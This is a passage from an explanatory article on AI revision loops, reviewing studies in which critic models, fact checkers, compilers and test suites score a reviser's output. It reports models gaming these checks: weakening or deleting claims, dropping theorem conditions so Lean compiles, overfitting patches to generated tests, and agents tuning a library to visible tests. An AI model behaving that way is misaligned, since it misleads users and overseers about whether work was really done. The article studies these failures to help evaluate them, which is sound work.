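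*LLM-REVal* (2025) found that model reviewers gave research papers higher scores after revision. A human check of whether the revisions had addressed the reviewers' points, covering 22 pairs, was consistent with this. But papers about limitations or risks tended to stay at low scores even after six rounds, although human reviewers had given comparable papers respectable marks and a conference had accepted several. Repeatedly revising a paper to raise such a critic's score therefore favors versions that tone down the limitations or risks. The study didn't measure whether this happened, and a quality score wouldn't reveal it.

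### Why a different model may not be enough

Replacing the critic with a model from another company removes the preference for its own style, but two models can still share a blind spot. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied judges that see an answer to a school mathematics problem without the correct solution. If $a$ is the share of answers that are right, the share that the judge accepts is

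$$p = a \cdot P(\text{accept} \mid \text{right}) + (1-a) \cdot P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong}).$$

A small Qwen model, working in a format that suppressed its reasoning, answered 21% of the problems correctly. As a judge, it accepted 96% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones, so the pass rate was

$$0.21 \times 0.96 + 0.79 \times 0.65 \approx 0.72.$$

Training the model to satisfy its own judge raised the pass rate to 94% but left accuracy at about 20%. Judges from two other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers than before the training. A panel of judges from three families, all of which had to agree, still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. The training makes this an extreme case, but Zhou found the same pattern without training when a model picked the best of many attempts at coding and competition mathematics.

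Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was given worked far better than adding judges. The judge then accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% when the prompt just told it to recompute. This works where a question has a definite answer. An editor could use it to check the figures and dates in a report, but it can't settle whether an essay is moving.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) rules out using one model judge to measure repairs that another requested. If the two judges make related errors, a revision that exploits those errors counts as an improvement. It scores revisions with programs and answer keys instead. Most prose has no answer key, so the practical choice is usually a fresh critic, with a person checking the important cases.

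### A test with a fresh critic

Someone who has run a loop can check the result in two separate steps. The first is about quality:

1. Take the source text and the final version, remove anything that shows which is which, and give each one to a critic from a different model family. The critic should not have seen the loop, its feedback or its scores.
2. Use the original rubric, and have the critic score each text several times in separate sessions. Alexander found that repeated scores for the same project differed by almost four points out of 100 on average, so a single pair of scores can mislead.
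3. Compare only scores from the same critic. In Kruthof's experiment, Opus was about half a point more generous than GPT-5.4 on a four-point scale, but the two agreed that pressure lowered adherence.
4. If the budget allows, run the reviser for the same number of rounds with no feedback and score that version too. The difference shows how much the critic contributed.

The second step checks fidelity. It needs a new session in which the critic sees both texts, the claim inventory and the list of requested changes. The critic should identify which claims from the source are missing, altered, stronger or weaker, and which claims are new, rather than judge which text is better. A person should read the answer and check the most important claims directly, because models miss a lot. Of the 486 constraints that both people and a model judge labelled in Kruthof's study, people marked 61 as stretched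 or violated and the judge marked 26.

| Fresh quality score | Fidelity | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Intact | Keep the final version. |
| Higher | Unrequested changes | Restore the lost claims and remove the inventions, then score it again. |
| No higher | Intact | Keep whichever version the writer prefers. |
| No higher | Unrequested changes | Go back to the source text. |

GPT-4's essay about happiness would probably do well in the first step, since the human raters tended to like GPT-4's later essays. In the second step, Lisa and the lonely semester would appear on the list of new claims, and the student could say whether either was true.

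## When the critic checks facts: correction, deletion and vagueness

A fact checker compares claims with evidence, so ornate prose shouldn't sway it the way it can sway a judge of essays. But the checker can only object to what a text asserts, so a reviser can satisfy it by making a faulty claim vague or deleting it, as happened with the corroded cables in the footbridge notice.

### Several ways to raise a precision score

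Fact checkers usually report *precision*, the share of a text's claims that the evidence supports. Take an invented leaflet about a lighthouse that makes ten claims, seven of them correct. Its precision is 7/10, or 70%. The county archive has the right figures for the other three, and a reviser could deal with them in any of these ways:

| Original leaflet | Corrected | Deleted | Made vague |
|---|---|---|---|
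| first lit in 1861 | first lit in 1867 | – | first lit in the nineteenth century |
| 34 metres tall | 24 metres tall | – | over 10 metres tall |
| had five keepers | had three keepers | – | had keepers |

Correcting the three errors leaves 10 correct claims out of 10, deleting them leaves 7 out of 7, and making them vague leaves 10 out of 10. All three leaflets score 100%, although only the corrected one gives the lighthouse's height. Claim retention doesn't distinguish them either, because it counts only the seven claims that the checker didn't object to, and every version keeps those.

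A second number, *recall*, catches the deletion. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, give the usual formulas for a text with $T$ claims, of which the evidence supports $S$:

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\!\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

$K$ is the number of correct claims that a full answer should contain. With $K = 10$, the leaflets score as follows:

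| Version | $S$ | $T$ | Precision | Recall | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 | 10 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Corrected | 10 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Errors deleted | 7 | 7 | 100% | 70% | 82% |
| Errors made vague | 10 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Errors kept, ten true but irrelevant claims added | 17 | 20 | 85% | 100% | 92% |

Recall still doesn't distinguish the vague leaflet from the corrected one. The padded leaflet, which retains all three errors, even scores higher than the leaflet without them.

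Detecting vagueness requires a measure of how specific each claim is. *InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) ranks the correct answers to a question by how informative they are. If the question is where Barack Obama was born, the United States, Honolulu and the Kapiolani Medical Center are all correct answers, listed here from least to most informative. The paper's training method gives a correct answer at level $j$ a reward of $1/\sqrt{j}$, where level 1 is the most informative. The hospital therefore gets 1, Honolulu about 0.71 and the United States about 0.58. Declining to answer gets 0 and a wrong answer gets −1. For a single text, it may be simpler to list each claim that the checker faulted and record whether the reviser corrected, weakened or deleted it.

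### Attribution and preservation

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, proposed scoring a correction on two things at once. Their system, also called RARR, writes questions about a passage, searches the web for answers, and edits the passage where it disagrees with what the search found. *Attribution* is the share of sentences in the result that the evidence fully supports. *Preservation* compares the edited passage $y$ with the original $x$:

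$$\text{Pres}(x,y) = \text{Pres}_{\text{intent}}(x,y) \times \max\!\left(1 - \frac{\text{Lev}(x,y)}{\text{length}(x)},\, 0\right)$$

The first factor is 1 if human raters find that the edit completely preserves the original's intent, and 0 otherwise. $\text{Lev}$ is the edit distance in characters. The overall score is the harmonic mean of average attribution $A$ and average preservation $P$, $2AP/(A+P)$. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so an editor that replaced every passage with a web page would score near zero, because it would have perfect attribution but almost no preservation.

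Gao and colleagues compared RARR with EFEC, an earlier fact-correcting editor, and LaMDA, a Google dialogue model that revises its own replies. These are the results on factual answers written by another Google model, PaLM:

| Editor | Attribution before | Attribution after | Intent preserved | Preservation | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFEC | 35.4 | 48.3 | 16.0 | 10.4 | 17.1 |
| LaMDA | 18.3 | 30.4 | 26.0 | 21.1 | 24.9 |
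| RARR | 35.4 | 43.4 | 90.0 | 83.1 | 57.0 |

EFEC is the best editor if judged by attribution alone. One passage named the judge who headed an Indian pay commission, said that the commission was created in 2014, and dated its report to 2016. The report came out in 2015, and RARR changed the year. EFEC returned a single sentence with only the claim that the commission was created in 2014. That sentence is fully attributable, but it omits the judge and the report.

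Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is a little unfair. EFEC had trained on single sentences, which probably explains why it kept producing them, and nobody had optimised LaMDA for preservation. RARR's high preservation also has a drawback, since more than half the sentences still lacked full support after editing. It tends to keep claims it can't attribute, including some inventions it should delete. But full support didn't require heavy rewriting. When the researchers edited 30 passages by hand until the evidence supported everything, preservation was still 88%.

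A correct edit can also leave a text inconsistent. RARR changed a claim that Homer Simpson has five fingers to say that he has four, but kept the conclusion that he needs only one hand to count to five. The conclusion also needed to change, but no evidence snippet prompted that edit.

### Higher scores without a correction

Some fact checkers give a whole text one score, which can rise even if the faulty claim is unchanged. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested six such metrics on summaries that contained errors. Human annotators had already made a minimally corrected version of each summary, so the researchers could compare the effect of a real correction with that of other changes. One of these changes was to append an unrelated sentence copied from the source document, which adds accurate text but leaves the error in place.

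With four of the metrics (SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck), the extra sentence often raised the score at least as much as the real correction did. It didn't have this effect on QuestEval, which compares answers to questions, but real corrections didn't meaningfully improve QuestEval's scores either. Only a prompt asking GPT-4o mini to rate consistency produced scores that rose after real corrections and mostly stayed the same after other edits.

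Adding phrases that contained no facts, such as "the document discusses", raised scores on the vulnerable metrics by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as a correction did. In one case, chosen because it was striking, MiniCheck's score for a claim about water's "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49.

GPT-4o mini had a different weakness, a slight bias towards well-known facts over the text it was checking against. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it encyclopedia articles altered to contradict such facts, each with one summary that matched the article and one that matched reality. It scored the summary that matched reality higher in 3.1% of cases. When the article was accurate, it scored the unsupported summary higher in 0.2% of cases. The error rate is low, but in a revision loop, such a checker could push an accurate report of a surprising finding back towards what the model learned in training.

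Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, ran similar tests on summaries of science fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers. They made seven kinds of change that should leave the facts intact, such as adding source text, and none of the six metrics they tested stayed stable throughout. The scores from a larger version of MiniCheck changed least, though it had trouble with negations that were logically equivalent to the original, especially in the legal texts. The test measures only stability, so a metric that gave every text the same score would have passed perfectly.

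Training a model against a fact checker reveals the same weaknesses, because the model learns whatever raises the score. Amatya and colleagues retested five methods for making models more factual. On biographies, a method called FAITH had the highest precision, 0.374 against 0.351 for the untrained model. It achieved this by giving one-sentence answers that averaged 0.4 supported claims each, compared with 12 for the untrained model. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports models that avoided errors by giving overly brief or uninformative answers.

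Rewarding the number of supported claims encourages padding instead. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), adding a reward for detail raised both precision and the number of correct facts. But the answers included many general truths that were less relevant to the question, and they beat the untrained model's answers in only 36.9% of comparisons. When a reward for relevance replaced the one for detail, the answers won 54.4% of comparisons, and precision was still 23.1 points above the untrained model's. A revision loop that keeps the highest-scoring version would favour the same short or padded texts.

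### What happened to claims that a checker rejected

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) tracked individual claims through a revision loop. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about European heart guidelines from memory. GPT-4.1-mini then checked each claim against five retrieved passages, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the rejected claims, for up to three rounds. The prompt for the first answer forbade hedging, because a checker can miss errors in hedged language, but the rewriting was harder to control.

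Across all runs, the checker rejected claims 606 times in its first pass. The researchers audited every rejection by hand, with a doctor confirming the genuine errors, and found that only 284 of the rejections were right. Grouping repeated claims left 160 distinct ones. This table shows what became of them, apart from eight that followed a different edition of the guidelines:

| Outcome | Genuine errors | Claims that agreed with the guideline | Claims that another source supported |
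|---|---|---|---|
| Final claim correct | 38 | 18 | 3 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 | 11 |
| Made wrong by rewriting | 4 | 15 | 0 |
| Kept unchanged | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Still rejected at the end | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Different outcomes in different runs | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 59 | 75 | 18 |

The loop corrected most of the errors. It also weakened 36 claims, only eight of which had been wrong. The other 28 were defensible, but the reviser made them vaguer until the checker stopped objecting. In another 15 cases, the checker rejected a correct claim and the reviser turned it into an error. When a reviser has to change a claim that was already sound, making it vague is probably the least harmful option.

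By the end, 85% to 95% of runs had no rejected claims left, depending on how the system searched the guidelines. Masimov and colleagues stress that an answer with no rejected claims isn't necessarily correct. They still judge the loop worthwhile, since only 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error that their analysis could identify. They describe the improvement as roughly tenfold, but this compares 284 faulty claims at the start with 32 faulty answers at the end. Those answers contained 49 faulty claims, so the number of faulty claims fell about sixfold. The correction process had introduced 17 of the 49.

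Another experiment compared deletion and rewriting directly. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, took 916 answers that a detector had flagged as unfaithful to their source documents. They applied three policies to the claims that a checker rejected: delete them, replace them with text from the source, or rewrite them. A replacement or rewrite that failed a further check could still end in deletion. Model judges then looked for unsupported content in the results:

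| Policy | Claims kept | Fall in answers judged faulty (Qwen judge) | Fall in answers judged faulty (Llama judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 62.0% | 39.2 points | 26.1 points |
| Replace with source text | 71.6% | 31.7 points | 22.3 points |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 28.4 points | 20.9 points |

Deletion looks best when answers are scored only by the judges' verdicts. This advantage comes partly from the measure itself, because a judge marks an answer as faulty if it finds even one unsupported passage, and a shorter answer has fewer passages to check. But deletion can also remove supported information. For the claim that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", the source supported the possible 15-year prison term but not the date. Deletion removed both, while rewriting kept the prison term.

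The figures for claims kept are also too high. When the checker rejected a claim about a restaurant's classy ambience, the replacement policy inserted a sentence about the restaurant's overwhelming menu, and the researchers' measure counted the original claim as kept.

Human annotators had marked the unsupported passages in these answers, and by their judgment many of the deletions were unnecessary. Of the 2,584 rejected claims that could be matched to the annotations, the annotators had marked only 1,035. The pipeline also edited 83.5% of the answers in which they had found no fault. The annotators may have missed some errors, since the model judges rated most of those answers as faulty too. Nobody tested whether readers found the edited answers more useful, so we can't tell from these results which policy is best.

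### Trading detail for accuracy on purpose

Saying less can also be a deliberate choice. Jiang and colleagues built a system that chooses how vague a claim should be. It asks a model the same question 100 times and groups the answers. Starting from the most common answer, it adds similar ones until the set covers a chosen share of the 100, then writes a claim that fits every answer in the set. When asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born, the answer widens from "Kiev" to a cultural centre "in central or eastern Ukraine" and then to anywhere in Ukraine.

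The researchers used questions with known answers to determine how wide the sets must be to keep the error rate below a limit. On SimpleQA, a collection of hard factual questions, they tried limits from 95% down to 55%. These limits are high because a small model gets most of the questions wrong. Accuracy on new questions rose steadily as the claims became vaguer, and it stayed within the guaranteed range. The same happened on easier questions from Google searches. Telling the model to be less specific worked badly, because the model tended to replace names with "someone" or "something" whether or not it was sure.

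The accuracy gains depend on a grading prompt that doesn't penalise vague answers. The paper reports that its small model was more accurate than GPT-4o on SimpleQA, but GPT-4o's published score of 38.2% is for exact answers. Rewritten claims can also become too vague to be useful. A version of the model trained to rewrite claims correctly left the founding date of the United States unchanged at every confidence level shown. It changed a less famous birthday, 8 May 1994, to "the year 1994" and then, at a higher confidence level, to "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate", which tells the reader almost nothing and doesn't follow from the date.

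Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, trade away whole facts instead of detail. A user asks for a biography and sets the share of its facts that must be correct. To train a model for this, the researchers split its answers into facts, had it rate its confidence in each, and removed the least certain ones until the rest met the target. They then tested it on 183 people's biographies. This is the percentage of biographies that met each target:

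| Method | 80% correct | 90% correct | 100% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about accuracy | 15.9 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Instruction only | 14.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Instruction and training | 18.7 | 12.6 | 23.6 |

The trained model still missed its target most of the time. The last row also shows, oddly, that users who wanted 80% would have done better to ask for 100%, since a biography with no errors meets the 80% and 90% targets too. Length is a likely reason. If each fact independently has a 90% chance of being right, a biography with 20 facts is entirely correct 12% of the time and one with three facts 73% of the time.

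Gong and colleagues also plot accuracy against informativeness. At about 90% accuracy, the trained model gave more facts than the untrained one with the same instruction, though the two curves are close. Their informativeness score counts every fact, correct or not, so an invented detail raises it. A count of supported facts would better measure what the reader gained.

A model's answers can become more accurate and more detailed at the same time. When Cohen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with rewards for specific answers and penalties for wrong ones, its accuracy on one set of questions rose from 61.1% to 74.8% and its informativeness score from 53.4 to 64.2. The model was evidently capable of more correct detail than it had been giving, and a reviser that makes every doubtful claim vaguer would never reveal this.

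### When deletion or hedging is the right revision

If nobody can establish whether a claim is true, a reviser who has to replace it with something precise can only guess. The scale in *InFact* shows when a less specific answer is the better bet. Suppose someone is certain that Obama was born in the United States and thinks with probability $p$ that they know the hospital. Naming the hospital earns $p - (1-p)$ on average, and naming the country earns 0.58, so the hospital is the better answer only if

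$$2p - 1 > 0.58, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > 0.79.$$

If the penalty for a wrong answer were five points instead of one, the threshold would rise to about 93%. A wrong drug dose can do far more harm than a missing one, so a medical text should hedge or omit claims that would be worth the risk where errors do less harm.

Two questions separate a justified deletion or hedge from a loss of substance. Was the claim true, or could someone have checked it? And did anyone tell the reader about the removal or weakening? Here is how they apply to the lighthouse leaflet, with two more claims added:

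| Claim | Evidence | Revision | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lighthouse is 34 metres tall. | The archive gives 24 metres. | "over 10 metres tall" | Loss of substance, because the right figure was available. |
| The lamp once burned whale oil. | True, but missing from the checker's documents. | Deleted | Loss of substance, because the claim was true. |
| A keeper's daughter saved nine sailors. | No record either way. | "According to local tradition", with a note that no record survives | Justified, and the reader knows why. |
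| A keeper's daughter saved nine sailors. | No record either way. | Deleted without a note | The deletion may be right, but nobody can question it. |

Automatic checkers handle cases like the whale oil worst, because they often treat unsupported claims as false. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims that an automatic checker had already judged. Where the two people agreed, the checker was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. It therefore makes sense to look for another source before deleting a rejected claim.

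Whether someone could have checked a claim depends on how much effort is reasonable. An editor might be expected to spend a week in the archive for a safety report, but not for a leaflet. If checking would take too much effort, the text can keep the claim and mark it as unverified. Gao and colleagues similarly recommend, for RARR, showing readers which parts of a revised text lack evidence, so that they don't assume the system has confirmed everything.

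Sometimes the person who commissioned a text needs to know what was left out, even though the public doesn't. Whoever commissioned the lighthouse leaflet can use a list of omissions because they may have the missing record, while a visitor has no use for one. A note to that person such as "removed the rescue story, no source found" is enough.

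## When the critic is a compiler or a test suite: repaired or only accepted

Compilers and test suites are attractive critics because they are unaffected by polished wording and usually return the same result each time they check the same program. *Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation* (2026) had seven models revise first drafts of Python programs on three benchmarks. When the models saw the results of running their drafts, correctness rose in 16 of the 21 combinations of model and benchmark and fell in none. When they relied on their own criticism of the same drafts, correctness fell in 16 combinations and rose in four.

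A compiler checks only the rules of the language, and a test suite covers only the inputs that someone thought to try, so a revision can pass either one without doing what the user wanted.

### How a theorem loses a condition and still compiles

Before a computer can check a proof, someone has to restate the theorem in a formal language such as Lean. Models now do much of this translation. The theorem that the square of an even number is even looks like this:

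```
theorem even_square (n : ℕ) (h : Even n) : Even (n^2) := by sorry
```

The first bracket introduces a natural number $n$, the second contains the condition that $n$ is even, and the conclusion follows the colon. The word `sorry` stands in for the proof, so Lean checks only the statement. Now remove the condition:

```
theorem even_square (n : ℕ) : Even (n^2) := by sorry
```

This version means that every square is even, which is false, since $3^2 = 9$. Lean still accepts it, because its type-checker only tests whether each expression is the right kind, for example whether "even" applies to a number. The type-checker never receives the English theorem, so a model that gets an error message about a condition can clear the error by deleting the condition. These translations have to be judged against the English theorem, since the first Lean draft may already be wrong.

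A false theorem will probably be noticed when nobody can prove it. An omission that makes a theorem easier to prove is harder to notice, and people make this mistake too. Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, found an example in a library of competition problems that volunteers had translated into Lean. The problem is to prove that any ten distinct two-digit numbers include two disjoint subsets with the same sum. The Lean version allows the subsets to be empty. Two empty sets are disjoint and both sum to zero, so the theorem is trivially true.

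### Compiling and meaning the same thing

*The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (Dai, Yan and Lin, 2026) sorted translations by whether they compile and whether they mean the right thing. The model DeepSeek V4-Pro translated 186 exercises, mostly from undergraduate textbooks, first in a single attempt and then with up to three retries in which it saw the compiler's errors. Claude Opus 4.7 compared each result with a reference translation. If a statement didn't compile, Opus judged whether it would be equivalent once the error was fixed.

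| | One attempt | With retries |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles, faithful | 95 | 131 |
| Compiles, not faithful | 16 | 10 |
| Doesn't compile, otherwise faithful | 61 | 41 |
| Doesn't compile, not faithful | 14 | 4 |

Of the 75 first attempts that failed to compile, 61 already had the right meaning. In one of them, the model wrote `Solvable` for a property that Lean's mathematical library calls `IsSolvable`. The compiler reported an unknown name without supplying the correct one, and the retries changed only the notation around `Solvable`.

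With retries, the number of statements that compiled rose from 111 to 141, and the number that were also faithful rose from 95 to 131. Because these totals don't show which statements changed, they suggest but don't establish that the loop repaired 36 statements and made the accepted ones more reliable.

### What moved between the cells

Dai and colleagues also matched the two results for each problem. Combining the two kinds of statement that didn't compile gives this table:

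| One attempt | With retries: compiles, faithful | With retries: compiles, not faithful | With retries: doesn't compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiles, faithful (95) | 92 | 3 | 0 |
| Compiles, not faithful (16) | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Doesn't compile (75) | 25 | 5 | 45 |

The bottom row matters most for judging a compiler as critic. Of its 30 newly accepted statements, five (17%) were unfaithful, close to the 14% among statements that compiled at the first attempt. So there is little sign that models often got past the compiler by sacrificing meaning. But the sample is small, and the true share of unfaithful statements could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 34%.

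In the top two rows, 17 statements that had already compiled changed category. Fourteen became faithful, and three that had been faithful no longer were. Compiler feedback can't explain these changes, because the procedure retries only after an error, and these statements had produced none.

The two columns probably come from separate runs with different first drafts. Both runs used temperature 0, but *Characterizing Multi-Hunk Patches* (2025) notes that output still varies at this setting because of details of the computing system. The judge could also have given different verdicts on identical statements. Another test by Dai and colleagues supports the first explanation. The model wrote four drafts without seeing any error messages, and the program kept the first one that compiled. This method also "rescued" 11 of the 16 unfaithful statements, so new drafts are enough to produce most of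 the effect.

If the statements that had already compiled are left unchanged, the loop raises the number of faithful statements from 95 to 120, not 131, and the number that compile with the wrong meaning rises from 16 to 21 instead of falling to 10. This correction is rough because some of the 30 newly accepted statements may also have compiled at the first attempt in the second run. Choosing among four drafts recovered 23 of the 61 faithful but non-compiling statements, the same number as the retries, so the experiment gives no evidence that the error messages themselves helped.

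A third method avoids comparing separate runs. The model filled in a structured form, a program converted the form into Lean, and the researchers recorded the round in which each statement first compiled. Of the 94 statements that compiled immediately, 89 were faithful (95%), compared with 40 of the 46 that needed at least one repair (87%). A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten, and the problems that needed repair were probably harder to begin with.

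### Two judges and two different results

All these counts rely on Opus. Dai and colleagues also used GTED, a program that converts two formal statements into trees and measures how much one tree must change to match the other. It found no improvement from the retries:

| Method | Compiles | Compiles and faithful, according to Opus | Compiles and faithful, according to GTED |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 59.7% | 51.1% | 44.1% |
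| Retries with compiler errors | 75.8% | 70.4% | 44.1% |
| First of four drafts that compiles | 76.3% | 70.4% | 43.5% |
| Structured form with retries | 75.3% | 69.4% | 32.3% |

Dai and colleagues agree with Opus, arguing that pressure from the compiler makes models restructure statements in ways that change the tree but not the meaning. Opus is clearly right in one example, where the two statements use different notations for the same type of function and GTED gives them a similarity of only 0.14.

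Opus may be wrong about some of them. The researchers sorted the disagreements using rules they had tuned on Opus's own explanations, and no Lean expert checked its verdicts. Their category of structural rewrites includes replacing "if and only if" with "if", which usually loses half of a theorem. GTED clearly rejects many good translations, since it accepted only about half of those that Opus accepted. The gain in faithfulness is probably real, but its measured size depends heavily on Opus's judgement.

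The reference translations contain errors too. Opus judged two statements unfaithful although they compiled both times, and in both cases the reference was wrong. One exercise is about the sum $1/2 + 1/3 + \dots + 1/n$, but the reference adds the same fraction $n$ times.

### Adding a check on meaning

A second critic might catch a lost condition that the compiler can't detect. Hirtz and colleagues tested this by having Qwen3.6-27B translate 300 competition problems into Lean under different kinds of feedback. In the first test, the model also had a written solution to each problem. One version of the loop gave it only compiler errors. The other added comments from a rater that compared the Lean statement with the English and looked for missing, wrong or extra parts, and this loop ended only when the statement satisfied both the compiler and the rater. A different model, Gemma4-31B, then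 judged each final statement four times, and a statement counted as faithful only if Gemma approved it every time.

| Feedback, up to five rounds | Compiles | Also passes the loop's own rater | Also passes the independent judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 54.7% | 52.7% |
| Compiler errors | 95.0% | 74.7% | 75.0% |
| Compiler errors and comments on meaning | 96.0% | 93.7% | 77.3% |

Comments on meaning raised the rater's figure by 19 points but the independent judge's by only 2.3, or seven problems out of 300. The independent judge's stricter rule doesn't explain the gap, because the two figures were almost equal before the rater joined the loop. In the essay-editing and translation loops, scores from the critic inside the loop also rose much faster than outside judgements. Here, too, the rater and the reviser were the same model.

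Compiler feedback alone did surprisingly well. With it, 81 more statements compiled and 67 more also passed the independent judge. That ratio of 83% matches the 25 out of 30 in Dai and colleagues' table, although the 81 and 67 are net changes rather than counts of individual statements. Hirtz and colleagues warn that models with only compiler feedback often get a statement to compile by deleting conditions. In their figures, however, the share of compiling statements that are faithful did not fall. It was 77% before the loop and 79% after it.

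Comments on meaning helped more when the model had no written solution. The share that compiled and satisfied the independent judge rose from 42.7% with compiler errors alone to 50.3% with both kinds of feedback, a gain of 23 problems. The longer loop used about two and a half times as many tokens. The paper also reports a large lead over a translator that other researchers fine-tuned, but that comparison changes both the model and the procedure, so it can't isolate the effect of the loop.

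### Guessed answers

Another kind of drift appeared when there was no written solution. Nearly all the problems were questions, such as "Find the minimum value of $f(x)$". A translator could state that a minimum exists and leave the value open. But a model may guess that the answer is 42 and write a theorem that $f(x)$ is never less than 42. Lean would also accept the statement with 43 in place of 42, so its acceptance doesn't show that the guess is correct.

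Hirtz and colleagues call this *answer leakage*. In a claim inventory, the answer is an unrequested addition even when it is right. When Qwen translated each problem in a single step, 72.6% of the questions that compiled contained an answer. There were 158 such statements, and 73 of the answers were wrong.

Feedback hardly affected leakage. The rate was 76.4% when the model received compiler errors and 70.9% when it also received comments on meaning. Telling the model not to solve the problem lowered the single-step rate to 63.0%. Splitting the translation into four stages reduced leakage far more, to 1.0% without a loop and 2.7% with either kind of feedback. One of these stages turned the question into an open statement before the model wrote any Lean.

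The independent judge missed the leaked answers and even favoured them, because the worked examples in its prompt favoured them too. With both kinds of feedback, single-step translation therefore scored 55.3%, against 50.3% for the four-stage version. When the researchers excluded statements with leaked answers, single-step translation scored 18.0% and the four-stage version scored 48.7%.

### Plausible patches and correct patches

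Programmers faced the same problem before language models existed. Researchers call a patch (a change to a program's code) *plausible* if the patched program passes all the available tests, and *correct* if the patched program does what it should.

The classic study, *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015), examined systems including GenProg, which searched through small edits to a program until it found one that passed the tests. GenProg's developers had reported fixes for 55 of 105 defects, but Qi and colleagues found correct patches for only two. For 37 of the 55, none of the patches even produced the right output on the existing tests. The scripts that ran the tests had errors, and some checked only that the program ended normally.

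Of the 110 GenProg patches that did pass, 104 had the same effect as a single deletion of functionality. Qi and colleagues also found that some of the patches they studied introduced security vulnerabilities. They built a system called Kali that can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct patches for three, while GenProg found plausible patches for 18 and correct patches for two. A revision loop that worked this way would satisfy the critic by removing substance from the text. When the researchers added tests that exposed the bad patches and ran GenProg again, it produced no patches, so the stronger tests blocked the bad repairs without leading it to good ones.

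Current systems write far better patches, but some of their plausible patches, meaning those that pass the tests, are still wrong. *BRIEF* (2026) gives a repair system a plan before it writes a patch. With GPT-6-Luna and an existing system called RepairAgent, the plan raised the number of plausible patches on a standard set of Java bugs from 74 to 336, and the number of correct ones from 59 to 256. The share of plausible patches that were wrong was 20% without the plan and 24% with it. The researchers decided which patches were correct by reading them.

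### When the loop aims at a test

Those figures compare finished patches, so they don't show what repeated revision adds. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured that on 449 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. One system wrote a patch, and another wrote a test based on the report. If the patch failed the test, a model revised the patch or the test for up to 15 rounds. The developers' own tests stayed hidden until the end.

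With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 first patches passed the generated test, and 50 of those failed the hidden tests. The loop then worked on the other 220 patches and got 22 of them to pass. Of those 22, 14 failed the hidden tests. The Lean experiment looks very different:

| | Lean statements, compiler as critic | Patches, generated test as critic |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted at the first attempt | 111 | 229 |
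| Of those, wrong | 16 (14%) | 50 (22%) |
| Newly accepted with the loop | 30 | 22 |
| Of those, wrong | 5 (17%) | 14 (64%) |

GPT-4o's results were similar, with 33% of the first group and 59% of the second failing the hidden tests.

The difference probably comes from the kind of error each critic caught. Most Lean drafts that failed to compile already had the right meaning and needed only a change of notation. A patch that fails a test is more likely to do the wrong thing, and the reviser has to work out the right behaviour from very few examples. The bugs left after the first attempt were presumably also harder.

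One report in the study concerned a web page that displayed stored data with the wrong quotation marks. The generated test checked one simple value, which the revised patch got right. But when a value couldn't be converted to the standard format, the patch displayed a blank placeholder where the page had previously shown data. The hidden test requires the value itself to appear.

Eight new patches passed the hidden tests, but the net gain was five, because one of them had already passed those tests before the loop and two other patches that had been right became wrong. In four of the 22 cases, the loop had changed the generated test, alone or together with the code. Showing the reviser only the verdict, without the test, didn't solve the problem either. Fewer patches passed it, and between 57% and 72% of those still failed the hidden tests.

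The loop worked much better when it was given the developers' tests for the new behaviour. Even so, 6% of Claude's passing patches and 11% of GPT-4o's broke something that had worked before, which tests for the requested change do little to prevent.

Newer agents write their own tests as they work, and passing these tests is weak evidence too. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents built software in successive stages. Only 52.7% of the stages that ended with a passing self-written test also passed the hidden tests for the new features. When the researchers compared attempts at the same stage, the pass rate on the hidden tests was 52.9% after a passing self-written test and 47.9% after a failing one.

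### A perfect score for the wrong product

A program can pass every test and still not be what the user asked for. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, asked two coding agents, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive data table as a library other programmers could reuse. A suite of 222 tests compared the rebuilt table's behaviour with the original's. The tests had to run on a demonstration page, because a library does nothing visible by itself.

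In six runs, the agents could not access the tests, and they delivered real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. In the other 12 runs, the agents could run the tests and see which ones failed. One of these agents never ran them, and its library passed 161. The libraries from the other 11 runs passed 221 or 222.

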